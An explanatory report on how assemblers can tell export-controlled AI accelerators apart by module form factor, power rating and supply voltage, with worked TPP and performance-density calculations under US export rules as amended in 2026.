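# Identifying AI accelerators by module form factor, power draw and cooling

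## Covered chips and the path from package to server

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the work of training an AI model and running it (inference). The most powerful ones go into data centers. The United States restricts their export, and an international agreement on AI could similarly count or limit them. A covered chip is one that a given export rule or agreement restricts or counts.

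Companies that assemble boards and servers receive these chips as finished parts. An employee with a part, or only its entry on a parts list, must decide whether a rule covers it. The employee can easily check the shape and connectors of the board that carries the chip (its form factor), its power draw, and its cooling hardware. Data-center accelerators and consumer graphics cards usually differ in all three, so each feature could serve as a marker, an observable sign from which the employee infers that the chip is covered. The inference is indirect because US rules define covered chips by computing performance, which these features do not measure.

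### From die to rack

Production of Nvidia's H200, a data-center accelerator, begins at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints many copies of the circuit on a disc of silicon, which is then sawn into bare rectangles called dies. The H200 has one large processor die of about 814 square millimeters.

The foundry or a specialist company then packages the die. It sets the die beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips piled on top of one another, and joins everything on a substrate that carries the wiring to the outside. The resulting part is called the package. Some other accelerators divide the processor among several chiplets, which are small dies that each do part of the job inside one package. US rules place separate duties on foundries and packaging companies.

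The package then goes onto a module, a small circuit board that holds one accelerator and mounts flat on a larger board called the baseboard. SXM is Nvidia's module format, and OAM is the open alternative. Nvidia also sells the H200 on a PCIe card, which fits the standard expansion slot that consumer graphics cards use. The baseboard usually holds eight modules and the links between them. A server maker completes the server by adding ordinary processors, main memory, network cards, power supplies and cooling. Several servers in one cabinet, with shared power and networking, make a rack. The industry numbers these stages of assembly, with L10 for a working server and L11 for a complete rack.

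Packaging is the dividing line because it changes what a person can observe. A bare die has no form factor or cooler, and its power draw depends on the clock speed and voltage the maker chooses for the finished product. After packaging and mounting, a lid or heat sink covers the dies, so measuring them requires disassembling the part. But the part now has a shape, a power rating and a cooler, and an assembler needs to know all three to build with it.

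A covered chip remains subject to US export controls after assembly, so a module, a baseboard and a server can all need a license because of the same package. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) tells exporters to assess computers, electronic assemblies and components by the chips inside them. Many of these goods already have their own entries on the control list. Those entries have a paragraph ending in ".z" for goods that contain a covered chip, so that exporters can tell them from other goods in the same entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The exporter must also put ".z" at the start of the goods' description in the electronic export filing.

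### Total Processing Performance and performance density

The control list has an entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out in full. Its main measure is Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), the step that matrix arithmetic repeats. The factor of 2 is there because makers' data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the figure that a maker prints as TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraflops (the same for floating-point numbers).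 The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Chips commonly do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, in which case both formats give the same TPP. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 teraflops at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's formats give different TPPs, the highest counts.

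A real data sheet needs one more correction. For the module version of the H200, Nvidia lists 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits, and notes that the figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips certain multiplications by zero and so doubles its nominal speed. An exporter must use the dense value, without the skipping, which is half as large:

TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia's 8-bit figure, 3,958 with sparsity, gives the same result. A reader who missed the note would get about 31,700, which would wrongly put the H200 above the 21,000 limit that now matters for sales to China.

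The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips. For the H200 it is about 19. It catches small but advanced chips, which a buyer could combine in larger numbers to replace a big one. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to count the whole logic die, including any memory built into it, and every layer of stacked logic, but to leave out HBM and any chiplet made with older planar transistors.

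An assembler can find a chip's TPP much more easily than its performance density. Calculating TPP takes a data sheet and one multiplication, because the bureau takes the peak rate to be the highest that the manufacturer claims in its literature. Performance density also requires the die area, which that literature often omits. Under the guidance, exporters who did not make the chip and don't know its density authorize the bureau to ask the designer, though the bureau expected to have the number already in most cases.

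Classifying a part is largely paperwork, because anyone who knows its model for certain can look up the rest. Markers become useful when the model name is missing, in doubt or possibly falsified.

### The limits in force in late 2026

Entry 3A090 classifies chips by the two measures and by whether they are "designed or marketed" for data centers. The data center criterion also affects two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which allow export without a license under stated conditions.

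| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither designed nor marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Covered; NAC and ACA unavailable | Covered; NAC or ACA possible |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Covered; NAC and ACA unavailable | Not covered |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Covered; NAC or ACA possible | Not covered |
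| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Covered; NAC or ACA possible | Not covered |
| Any other combination | | Not covered | Not covered |

The first two rows correspond to paragraph 3A090.a and the next two to the less strict 3A090.b. This two-paragraph structure dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an earlier set of criteria. The H200, at about 15,800, far exceeds the first row's threshold. A chip that qualifies for an exception is still covered, since its exporter has to meet the exception's conditions.

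The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the licensing rules around these limits in 2026, first in January. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, though both still need a license. Applicants must report the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP, but the rule sets no limit on it. Before shipment, an independent US laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package, but not its power consumption. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

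The second change took effect on November 19, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and which would have required a license to export the most powerful chips to any country. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the license requirement again applies to three groups of countries, including Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, such as China). It now also applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.

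The November rule also introduces a TPP threshold for a whole data center. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. About 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight modules each, reach that total. Server makers can therefore no longer tell from a chip's specifications alone whether a server needs a license, because that also depends on how much computing power the buyer rents out and to whom.

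The TPP and density limits in the table appear to still apply. The bureau's summary of the November changes lists none affecting them, and Morrison Foerster describes the new control as applying to chips classified under the existing entry. But the rule amends the part of the regulations that contains 3A090, so a company with a product close to a limit should check the current wording.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centers

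The phrase "designed or marketed" refers to what the maker built the chip for and how the maker sells it, and either one is enough to meet the test. If the chip's TPP is below 4,800, the test determines whether the entry covers it at all. At 4,800 or above, the entry covers the chip regardless, and the test determines only whether the exporter can use NAC or ACA. A graphics card sold purely for gaming is therefore covered once its chip reaches 300 dense teraflops at 16 bits, which is a TPP of 4,800.

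Neither this test nor the performance limits use form factor, power draw or cooling as a criterion. For processors, the criteria in entry 3A090 are TPP, performance density and the data-center question. Transistor counts and the presence of HBM matter only in the bureau's rules on what foundries and packaging companies must presume about a chip.

The procedure for NAC shows most clearly how an exporter documents which market a chip is for. NAC is the exception for shipments to Macau, to Group D:5 countries and to companies headquartered there, and its users must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 days ahead. ACA, the exception for most other destinations under the license requirement, needs no such notice. In December 2023, BIS guidance asked for the chip's TPP, its performance density, and a data sheet or other document showing how the item is designed and marketed,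 in particular whether for data-center or consumer use. BIS moved this request into the regulation itself in April 2024. The bureau's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* contains the text.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions for exporters, *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, still included the request in August 2026. The request probably remains under the November rule too. NAC is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so withdrawing that rule does not by itself remove NAC, and the bureau does not list NAC among the November rule's main changes. The caution about wording applies here too, because the November rule amends the part of the regulations that contains NAC.

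A chip's specifications alone do not guarantee the exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews each notification for national security concerns and may require a license application because of the quantity, the buyer or the intended use. Because eligibility can depend on these factors, the bureau declined to publish a list of NAC products against which an assembler could check part numbers. An assembler also cannot rely on another exporter's approval, because each approval is valid only for the company that applied.

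Physical features might still help show whether a chip is a data-center product. A module that fits only an eight-accelerator baseboard is hard to present as a consumer product, regardless of its marketing. A PCIe form factor is much weaker evidence that a chip is a consumer product, since makers sell PCIe cards to both gamers and data centers. These features don't establish a chip's TPP, which has to be determined from other information.

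### False negatives and false positives

A marker produces a false negative when it misses a covered chip and a false positive when it flags an uncovered one. If an assembler treats every module as covered and every PCIe card as uncovered, a covered accelerator on a PCIe card is a false negative, and a module whose chip falls below all the limits is a false positive.

Some of these errors would remain even if the markers worked perfectly, because form factor, power and cooling at best separate data-center hardware from consumer hardware, and the law uses a different test. A method that sorted the two kinds of hardware perfectly would still misclassify a gaming card with a TPP of 5,000, which is covered, and a data-center accelerator with a TPP of 1,500, which is not.

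The two errors also affect different people in different ways. After a false negative, a covered chip may leave the country without a license, and the assembler may have broken the law. A false positive causes a delay while someone checks the data sheet, which is a minor burden if it happens rarely. How often it happens depends on the mix of chips passing through the factory. Suppose a marker catches 95 percent of covered chips and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. In a plant where half the chips are covered, 95 percent of its flags are correct. In a plant that makes mostly consumer cards, where one chip in a hundred is covered, only about 16 percent of its flags are correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

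## Module forms: SXM, OAM and their successors

Form factor is the only one of the three markers that an assembler can check with a ruler. Before 2016 it did little to identify data-center accelerators, because makers put them on the same kind of card as gaming graphics processors. That year Nvidia put its fastest accelerator, the P100, on a flat module, and other makers later did the same with their largest chips. Since about 2024, some accelerators have used boards that fit neither of the two established module formats.

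### The PCIe card and why accelerators left it

A PCIe card has a row of metal contacts along one edge, which slides into a slot on the computer's main board so that the card stands at a right angle to it. A full-size slot has 16 lanes (written x16), each with one pair of wires for sending data and one for receiving it. The slot also supplies up to 75 watts. A card that draws more gets the rest at 12 volts through a cable from the power supply. Under the current card standard, a single 16-pin plug can deliver 600 watts, and makers treat that as the limit for a card.

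Nvidia announced the P100 in two forms, a module for new servers and a card for existing ones. Nvidia's *Tesla P100 PCIe GPU Accelerator* lists the card at 250 watts, with an x16 edge connector and one 8-pin plug of the type that powers CPUs on server boards. Gaming cards of that period used a different 8-pin plug, so the plug was a better clue to a card's market than the slot. Both kinds of card now use the same 16-pin plug, so it no longer distinguishes them.

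A card works well for an accelerator that runs alone. When several accelerators train a large model together, they constantly exchange results, and the slot becomes a bottleneck. Nvidia therefore gave the P100 module NVLink, a direct connection between accelerators. Nvidia's P100 white paper lists NVLink's speed as 160 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, five times that of an x16 slot of the same generation.

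Cards can have direct links too, but only through extra connectors and cables. Linking each of eight cards to the seven others takes 28 cables (8 × 7 ÷ 2). Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules*, which argued for an open module format in 2019, lists the drawbacks of these cables: they make a server less robust and harder to repair, limit how the cards can connect to one another, and obstruct the cooling air. Facebook also found it harder to raise a card's power than a module's.

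Signal loss is the least visible of these problems. A fast electrical signal weakens as it passes through circuit boards and connectors. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the signal's power to a tenth. The open module standard gives an example budget of 30 decibels between two accelerators, so a thousandth of the power arrives. Each module, including its connector, is allowed 8 decibels, which leaves 14 for the baseboard between them. On a card, the signal has to run to one edge of the card and through the slot before it reaches the main board.

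A module avoids the detour because its contacts are underneath. It plugs into the baseboard through mezzanine connectors, which join two parallel boards a few millimeters apart. Because the contacts don't have to fit along one edge, there is room for far more of them. The two connectors on an OAM have 1,376 contacts, compared with 164 on an x16 card edge.

### OAM, the open format

Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu contributed the first OAM specification in 2019 to the Open Compute Project, an industry organization that publishes hardware designs. They wanted to make it faster to fit new accelerators into servers. According to the Open Compute Project, this generally took 6 to 12 months when the server was built around proprietary hardware. AMD later used OAM for its MI325X, and Intel used it for its Gaudi 3.

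*OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0*, by Zhao, Jin and colleagues, defines the 2019 version of OAM. Version 2.0, from March 2023, is the Open Compute Project's *Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI)* base specification. Modules built to the two versions look alike, but they do not fit each other's baseboards because the connectors are 5 millimeters further apart in version 2.0.

| | OAM 1.0 (2019) | OAM 2.0 (2023) |
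|---|---|---|
| Module board | 102 × 165 mm | 102 × 170 mm |
| Distance between the two connectors | 102 mm | 107 mm |
| Connector type | Molex Mirror Mezz | Molex Mirror Mezz Pro, 688 pins each |
| Maximum power | 350 W at 12 V, or 700 W at 48 V | 1,000 W at 44 to 59.5 V |
| Links to other modules | Up to 7, each with 16 to 20 lanes | Up to 7, each with 16 lanes |
| Links to the server's main processor | One or two, x16 | One or two, x16 |

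The change in power supply matters most for identification. In 2019 an OAM could still run on 12 volts, as a PCIe card does. Version 2.0 modules take their main power at roughly four times that voltage, so the same pins can deliver more power. They keep 12 volts only as an optional supply of up to 50 watts for secondary circuits. An accelerator with a 48- or 54-volt supply running to its connector is therefore not a standard PCIe card.

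A baseboard usually holds eight modules in two rows of four, with one row turned by 180 degrees. Each module needs seven links to connect directly to all the others. If every link uses all 16 lanes, no lanes remain for connections outside the baseboard, so the specification recommends limiting links on the board to eight lanes each where a design needs room to expand. The specification also covers systems of 4 and 16 modules, so a rule that counted only boards with eight positions would miss some valid designs.

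Modules are best installed on an assembly line. Two pins guide the module into place, and four long screws pass through it and the baseboard into a metal plate below. Each connector can need up to 344 newtons of force, so a module with two may need up to 688 newtons, about the weight of a 70-kilogram person. Springs under the board help push the module off when a technician removes it.

The OAM specification sets no minimum performance. A manufacturer can put any accelerator, or several small ones, on a module as long as it meets the mechanical and electrical requirements. An OAM could therefore carry a chip with a TPP of 1,000 or 100,000.

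### SXM, the proprietary format

SXM is older and more common than OAM, but the public knows less about it. Nvidia called the P100's format SXM2, and its data sheet gives the module a maximum of 300 watts. The module did not fit any existing server. Microway, which builds compatible servers, told buyers in *NVIDIA Tesla P100 NVLink 16GB GPU Accelerator (Pascal GP100 SXM2) Up Close* that they would need a system with the new sockets.

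Nvidia has never published a full description of the module. Nine years after the P100, the SXM2 socket's drawings and list of pin functions were still under nondisclosure agreements. Benchoff (2025), in *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, worked them out by testing an adapter board from China with a multimeter and measuring the socket with calipers. The module has two Amphenol Meg-Array connectors. One carries 12-volt power and the PCIe connection to the server, and the other carries NVLink. The adapter omits the NVLink connector and connects a single module to an ordinary PCIe slot, so a machine that looks like a desktop PC can contain an SXM part.

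More is public about the baseboard. Nvidia calls its line of eight-module baseboards HGX, and *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes the version for the H100, whose modules are called SXM5. The baseboard measures 553 by 416 by 153.2 millimeters without its outer connectors and weighs about 32 kilograms when fully populated, with heat sinks. It draws up to 6,860 watts at a nominal 48 to 54 volts. The eight modules account for 5,600 watts, at 700 each, and the remaining 1,260 cover everything else on the board, including four NVSwitch chips that route data between the modules. The specification gives the position and type of every connector on the outside of the baseboard, but does not describe the connector between a module and the baseboard. It refers server designers to a separate Nvidia guide for some other details.

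A server maker often doesn't need to know the inner connector, because it buys the baseboard with the modules already installed. Lenovo Press, which publishes Lenovo's product guides, lists the H200 modules as complete boards and marks them "Controlled". *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* does the same for the next generation and explains that the label means the US government bars certain markets from receiving the product. Staff at a company with such a list can look up a board's status by part number and need the form factor only to check that the delivery matches the paperwork.

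The numbering has also become less clear. Lenovo calls the B200's format SXM6, but Nvidia's current HGX page lists only "Blackwell SXM", "Blackwell Ultra SXM" and, for the 2026 generation, "Rubin SXM". If a rule listed SXM5 and SXM6 by number, an assembler would have to guess whether it covered a Rubin module.

A rule that listed every SXM module would have a different problem, because SXM modules vary enormously in performance. The TPP figures below are calculated from the manufacturers' peak rates without sparsity.

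| Accelerator | Format | Power rating | Approximate TPP | Covered by entry 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | SXM2 | 300 W | 340 | No |
| V100 | SXM2 | 300 W | 1,900 | No |
| A100 | SXM4 | 400 W | 5,000 | Yes |
| H100 and H200 | SXM5 | 700 W | 15,800 | Yes |
| B200 | SXM6 (Lenovo's name) | 1,000 W | 36,000 | Yes |
| Rubin | Rubin SXM | 2,300 W | 140,000 | Yes |

Rubin's performance figure is preliminary, and its power rating comes from *Stay Cool, Scale Fast*, by the server maker ASUS. Even so, the newest module has about 400 times the TPP of the oldest. The V100 comes closest to the boundary. Nvidia's *Tesla V100* (2017) gives the module a peak of 120 teraflops at 16 bits, so its TPP is 120 × 16 = 1,920. The die measures about 815 square millimeters, so the performance density is 2.4, below the 3.2 at which a chip with this TPP is covered. An assembler who treated every SXM module as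 covered would be wrong about both SXM2 products in the table. These are old parts that mostly circulate second-hand, so the error would affect a refurbisher much more than a new-server factory.

### Parts with few other uses

Connector orders could reveal a module-based product before any accelerator arrives. An OAM 2.0 baseboard for eight modules needs 16 Mirror Mezz Pro connectors. The baseboard uses the same Molex part, number 218910-1115, whether the modules sit 5 or 8 millimeters above it. A company that builds baseboards would have to order that part in multiples of 16, and its supplier would see the orders.

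The connector alone doesn't prove that a board is for accelerators. Supermicro's *G1SMH (For SuperServer Only)* describes a server board that attaches Nvidia's Grace CPU Superchip, an ordinary processor rather than an accelerator, through four connectors of the Mirror Mezz family. Amphenol also sells the Meg-Array connector, used on the SXM2 module, for other equipment. A layout of eight pairs of connectors 107 millimeters apart, each pair with a 48-volt supply and four screw holes around it, is more distinctive. A baseboard maker can see this layout in the design files well before production.

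NVSwitch chips have even fewer other uses, since they serve only to connect Nvidia accelerators to one another. But only Nvidia's systems contain them, so their absence provides no information about an AMD or Intel board.

The outline of the baseboard is a less specific sign, because the proprietary and open designs have become similar. In 2019, Facebook planned for a baseboard 416 millimeters wide, to fit a standard 19-inch rack, and the HGX board has the same width. Nvidia later gave its HGX specification to the Open Compute Project, partly so that other makers' accelerators could use the same server enclosures. According to the project's *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec to OCP OAI*, version 2.0 of the open baseboard would build on that specification. An observer can therefore use the outline to recognize either kind of board, but cannot tell from it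 which chips the board carries.

The baseboard has also changed less than the modules. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that Nvidia designed the B100, a 700-watt relative of the B200, so that a server maker could replace an H100 baseboard with a B100 baseboard without redesigning the server's power supply or cooling. An inspector can therefore use one description of the baseboard for both generations, but the shape reveals little about performance, since the accelerators on the newer board are considerably faster.

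### Boards that replace the module

Both module formats are designed for groups of eight accelerators on a shared baseboard. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 accelerators in one rack, so most of the links have to leave the board. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the rack contains 36 GB200 units, each with two Blackwell accelerators and one Grace CPU. Nvidia calls each unit a superchip, but it is a circuit board with three processors. Two of these boards fit in a server tray, and their NVLink connectors plug into cable cartridges at the back of the rack.

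Superchip boards carry accelerators without SXM modules. In the GB200 NVL4, a version with four accelerators and two CPUs, all six processors are soldered to one board, according to Lockwood. An assembler who receives a superchip board sees memory, a CPU and accelerators side by side, with no separate module to measure and no row of eight identical heat sinks. The accelerator is the same B200 that Nvidia sells as an SXM module, but in the superchip it can run at 1,200 watts instead of 1,000. Its peak at 16 bits rises from 2,250 to 2,500 teraflops, for a TPP of 40,000. A rule that named only SXM and OAM would not cover these chips, and each rack holds 72 of them.

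AMD has made a similar move with the MI455X, launched on July 23, 2026, which its product page lists under a new name, Enhanced Accelerator Module (EAM). AMD designed the chip for its Helios rack, which holds 72. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* describes the server tray, in which four EAMs share one CPU. The tray weighs 170 pounds and takes about 265 pounds of force to push into the rack. According to The Next Web, samples were due in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027, so most assemblers have yet to handle one.

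AMD's product page gives no dimensions or connector for the EAM and does not explain the new name, but AMD may have left OAM partly because it needed more bandwidth. The seven links of an OAM 2.0 module have 112 lanes in total, and the connectors support up to 112 gigabits per second on each lane, or about 12.5 terabits per second in each direction. The MI455X has 36 links of 400 gigabits per second, according to ServeTheHome. Together they carry 14.4 terabits per second, not counting the connections to the CPU and to the network outside the rack.

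The engineers behind OAM had anticipated this in an August 2024 message about the format's future, posted in the Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2023) software repository. Activity in the group had fallen noticeably. New designs were going well beyond OAM in power and scale, and makers were optimizing them for a whole rack and sometimes for a single customer. Large customers' differing requirements made it harder to agree on a common format. The group said the trend toward custom designs was contrary to what its community wanted, and proposed a survey, a workshop and a new roadmap.

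The group also wrote that makers were pushing more power into PCIe cards. It expected these cards to serve accelerators below 1 kilowatt, the range that OAM had covered until then. This shift may complicate identification by form factor more than a new board at the top of the market would, because a new board is conspicuous, whereas a PCIe accelerator such as the H200 card has the same connector as a gaming card. To get from 600 watts to nearly 1 kilowatt, card makers would need a second power plug or a revised standard, but neither would necessarily change the slot.

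Boards that cloud companies design for themselves are harder still to list. Google designs its own boards for its TPU accelerators, typically with four to a board, and Amazon builds its Trainium chips into its own servers. Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators mainly in Huawei systems. The Open Compute Project named both Google and Huawei as collaborators on OAM in 2019, so a company's support for the standard does not show which boards it uses. An ODM that builds a custom board works from the customer's drawings and part numbers, so it knows exactly what it is making, but a government's list of public format names would not help it decide whether the board is covered.

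### What a list of named formats would catch

If a government had listed all versions of SXM and OAM at the end of 2023, its list would still include Nvidia accelerators on eight-module baseboards and AMD and Intel accelerators on OAMs in late 2026. Nvidia still uses the eight-module design and offers a version of Rubin in it. The list would miss the GB200 and its successors, the MI455X, custom boards, and every covered chip on a PCIe card. It would also needlessly include the P100 and V100.

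How often the list would need revision depends on how specific it is. If it named versions, it would go out of date almost every year, because at least eight of the eleven years from 2016 to 2026 brought a new or revised format. The Open Compute Project, for example, released OAM in 2019 and revised it in 2020, 2022 and 2023. If the list named only families, it would have needed two additions in the past three years, for superchip boards and for the EAM. A regulator that has been amending its chip rules about once a year could keep up with that pace. The list would still lag behind new products, because a maker can ship a new format as soon as it is ready, while an amendment has to wait until someone notices the gap.

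A description would stay current longer than a list of names. It could cover any board that carries an accelerator, has no PCIe edge connector, and has direct high-speed links to other accelerators. This description fits SXM, OAM, the EAM and the GB200 superchip, and would probably fit the next format too. It would also fit most custom boards, and their makers could check this against their own drawings. No such description can cover the H200 on a PCIe card without also covering gaming cards, so for cards an assembler has to identify the chip itself.

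## Power draw: what the wattage shows

For PCIe cards, an assembler needs a test other than form factor. Power is an obvious candidate, because a server maker must know a part's wattage to choose power supplies. Some part names include the wattage. For example, Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the eight-module H100 board as "HGX H100 80GB 700W 8-GPU". But wattage is hard to interpret, because makers differ in what they count and newer chips usually get more computing out of each watt.

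### What a power rating covers

Almost all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat, so one figure can describe both the power supply and the cooling it needs. The usual figure is thermal design power (TDP), the sustained heat in watts that the cooling must remove. Nvidia defines it as a level for planning power and cooling, and says it is "not a prediction of observed workload power". An accelerator with a TDP of 1,000 watts may draw well below that for most of the day.

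Total or typical board power (TBP) is a rating for the whole card or module. It covers the processor and the other parts on the board, such as the circuits that convert the supply voltage. If a packaged chip consumes 900 watts and the converters beside it waste another 100, its maker could accurately publish 900 watts for the chip or 1,000 watts as the TBP.

The label on a power rating doesn't reliably show which parts the maker counted. AMD's brochure for the MI350P, an accelerator on a PCIe card, labels the same 600 watts "TDP" in the text and "maximum TBP" in the specifications. Lenovo Press uses a third term, "Total Graphics Power", for the B200's 1,000 watts. A 10 percent difference between two makers' ratings may therefore reflect only what each of them counted, so a rule with a wattage limit would have to specify which parts to count.

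It would also have to define a duration. A chip's activity can jump within microseconds, and its power briefly exceeds the TDP. Engineers call the level that the supply must tolerate during such a jump excursion design power. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification* gives an example, which for a 1,000-watt module works out as follows:

| Power | Longest duration |
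|---|---|
| 2,000 W | 20 microseconds |
| 1,750 W | 2 milliseconds |
| 1,500 W | 5 milliseconds |
| 1,250 W | 10 milliseconds |
| 1,100 W | 20 milliseconds |

These peaks are too short to heat the module much, so the cooling can be sized for the TDP. But an engineer with a fast instrument could measure twice the rated power on a module that is working normally.

Dividing a server's power by its number of accelerators can overstate the accelerator's rating by 30 to 50 percent, because the total includes processors, networking and other parts. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator is rated at 2,300 watts at most. The server maker GIGABYTE (2026) gives about 24 kilowatts for a system with eight Rubin accelerators, or 3,000 watts per accelerator. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts a rack of eight such systems at about 225 kilowatts, or 3,500 watts per accelerator.

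### Why large chips reach a kilowatt

A working processor uses most of its power to switch transistors on and off. Each time a signal changes, the chip charges or discharges a tiny amount of capacitance in the wires and transistors. The total is approximately:

P = α × C × V² × f

C is the capacitance of the whole chip, and α (the activity) is the share of it that switches in an average clock cycle. V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Transistors that are not switching also leak some current, which adds to the total power.

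AI accelerators have high capacitance and high activity. Capacitance grows with the amount of silicon, and accelerators have gone from one large die to several in the same package, such as the eight compute dies in AMD's MI355X. Activity is high because matrix arithmetic keeps thousands of multipliers busy at once, whereas much of an ordinary processor sits idle at any moment.

Until the mid-2000s, each generation of smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage, which kept the power drawn by a given area of silicon roughly constant. Transistors leak too much current if the voltage drops further, so voltages have fallen much more slowly since then, and adding silicon now adds a lot of power.

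Raising the clock speed increases power even more, because a faster clock usually requires a higher voltage, and power rises with the square of the voltage. According to AMD's data sheet, the MI355X has twice the compute units and memory of the MI350P, a card of the same generation, and a peak clock of 2.4 gigahertz instead of 2.2. At the same clock and voltage, the MI355X should need about 1,200 watts, twice the card's 600, but it is rated at 1,400. It therefore uses 17 percent more power per compute unit for a 9 percent faster clock. If the voltage had risen in proportion to the clock, the formula would give 30 percent (1.09³ ≈ 1.30). The comparison is rough, since the MI355X also powers seven links to other modules that the card lacks.

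### From 300 to 2,300 watts

Nvidia's modules went from 300 watts for the P100 in 2016 to 1,000 for the B200, and AMD's MI355X reached 1,400 in 2025.

A module's power rating can exceed its format's published limit. The MI355X, an OAM, is rated at 1,400 watts, 40 percent above the format's stated maximum of 1,000 watts. The connectors' main supply pins can carry much more than that, 100 amps at 44 volts, or 4,400 watts.

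Rubin's rating is less certain because Nvidia's public specifications omit it. Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet for Vera Rubin mentions the accelerator's power only in the notes to some charts, which assume 1,800 watts for each Rubin on a four-accelerator board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays an unofficial report that Nvidia had raised the rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. The stated motive was to stay clearly ahead of AMD's MI455X, which analysts expected to draw about 1,700 watts.

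Server makers' documents support the higher figure. 2CRSi's *Powering the Next Generation of AI in Every Data Center* lists the eight-module Rubin board with a TDP of 2,300 watts, the same figure ASUS gives.

Both figures may be correct. Nvidia's accelerators have a MaxP setting for the highest power and a MaxQ setting for the best performance per watt. Hashrate Index, an industry site, lists Rubin at about 2,300 watts in MaxP and 1,800 in MaxQ. The site is a weaker source than a maker's data sheet, but the two settings would explain why Nvidia's chart notes differ from the server makers' specifications. Rubin server makers still have to design for 2,300 watts, because Nvidia tells its customers to size the equipment in and around the rack for MaxP.

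### Supply voltage as a marker

Higher power has changed how electricity reaches the chip. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 1,000-watt module needs about 83 amps at 12 volts but only 18.5 at 54 volts. The heat lost in a conductor equals the current squared times the resistance. In a path with a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm, 83 amps would waste 6.9 watts and 18.5 amps would waste 0.34 watts, about a twentieth as much.

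The higher voltage also reduces the number of power pins needed. Each power pin on an OAM can carry about 1 amp, so a 1,000-watt module would need 83 supply pins at 12 volts and 19 at 54, plus pins for the return current. The chip runs at roughly 1 volt, so it draws about 1,000 amps. Converters on the module sit beside the package to keep the path for this current short.

For an assembler, input voltage has an advantage over wattage because software settings can't change it. The design of the board and connector determines the voltage, and an OAM also stores its input power mode electronically, alongside its TDP. Voltage also correctly separates some of Nvidia's covered modules from uncovered ones. The SXM2 socket for the P100 and V100, which are not covered, supplies 12 volts, whereas the baseboard for the H100, which is covered, takes 48 to 54 volts.

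This match is partly a coincidence of timing, because a weak chip can run on 54 volts too. The OAM specification allows a supply as low as 40 volts for modules below 450 watts, so its designers expected some smaller accelerators to use the same power pins. The larger problem is that covered chips on standard PCIe cards take 12 volts, as gaming cards do, so a test for a 48- or 54-volt supply would miss all of them.

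An assembler also has to check the voltage at the module. GIGABYTE's *G2L4-SD4-LA08*, a server with eight Rubin modules, takes 54 volts from a busbar, a metal bar that distributes power inside the rack. Nvidia's own design for eight-Rubin systems uses standard racks with traditional power supplies, so servers with the same accelerators can receive power differently. Using busbars to identify accelerators can also produce false positives, because racks of ordinary processors and racks of storage share busbars and power shelves with the accelerator racks, according to Nvidia's description of its Rubin generation.

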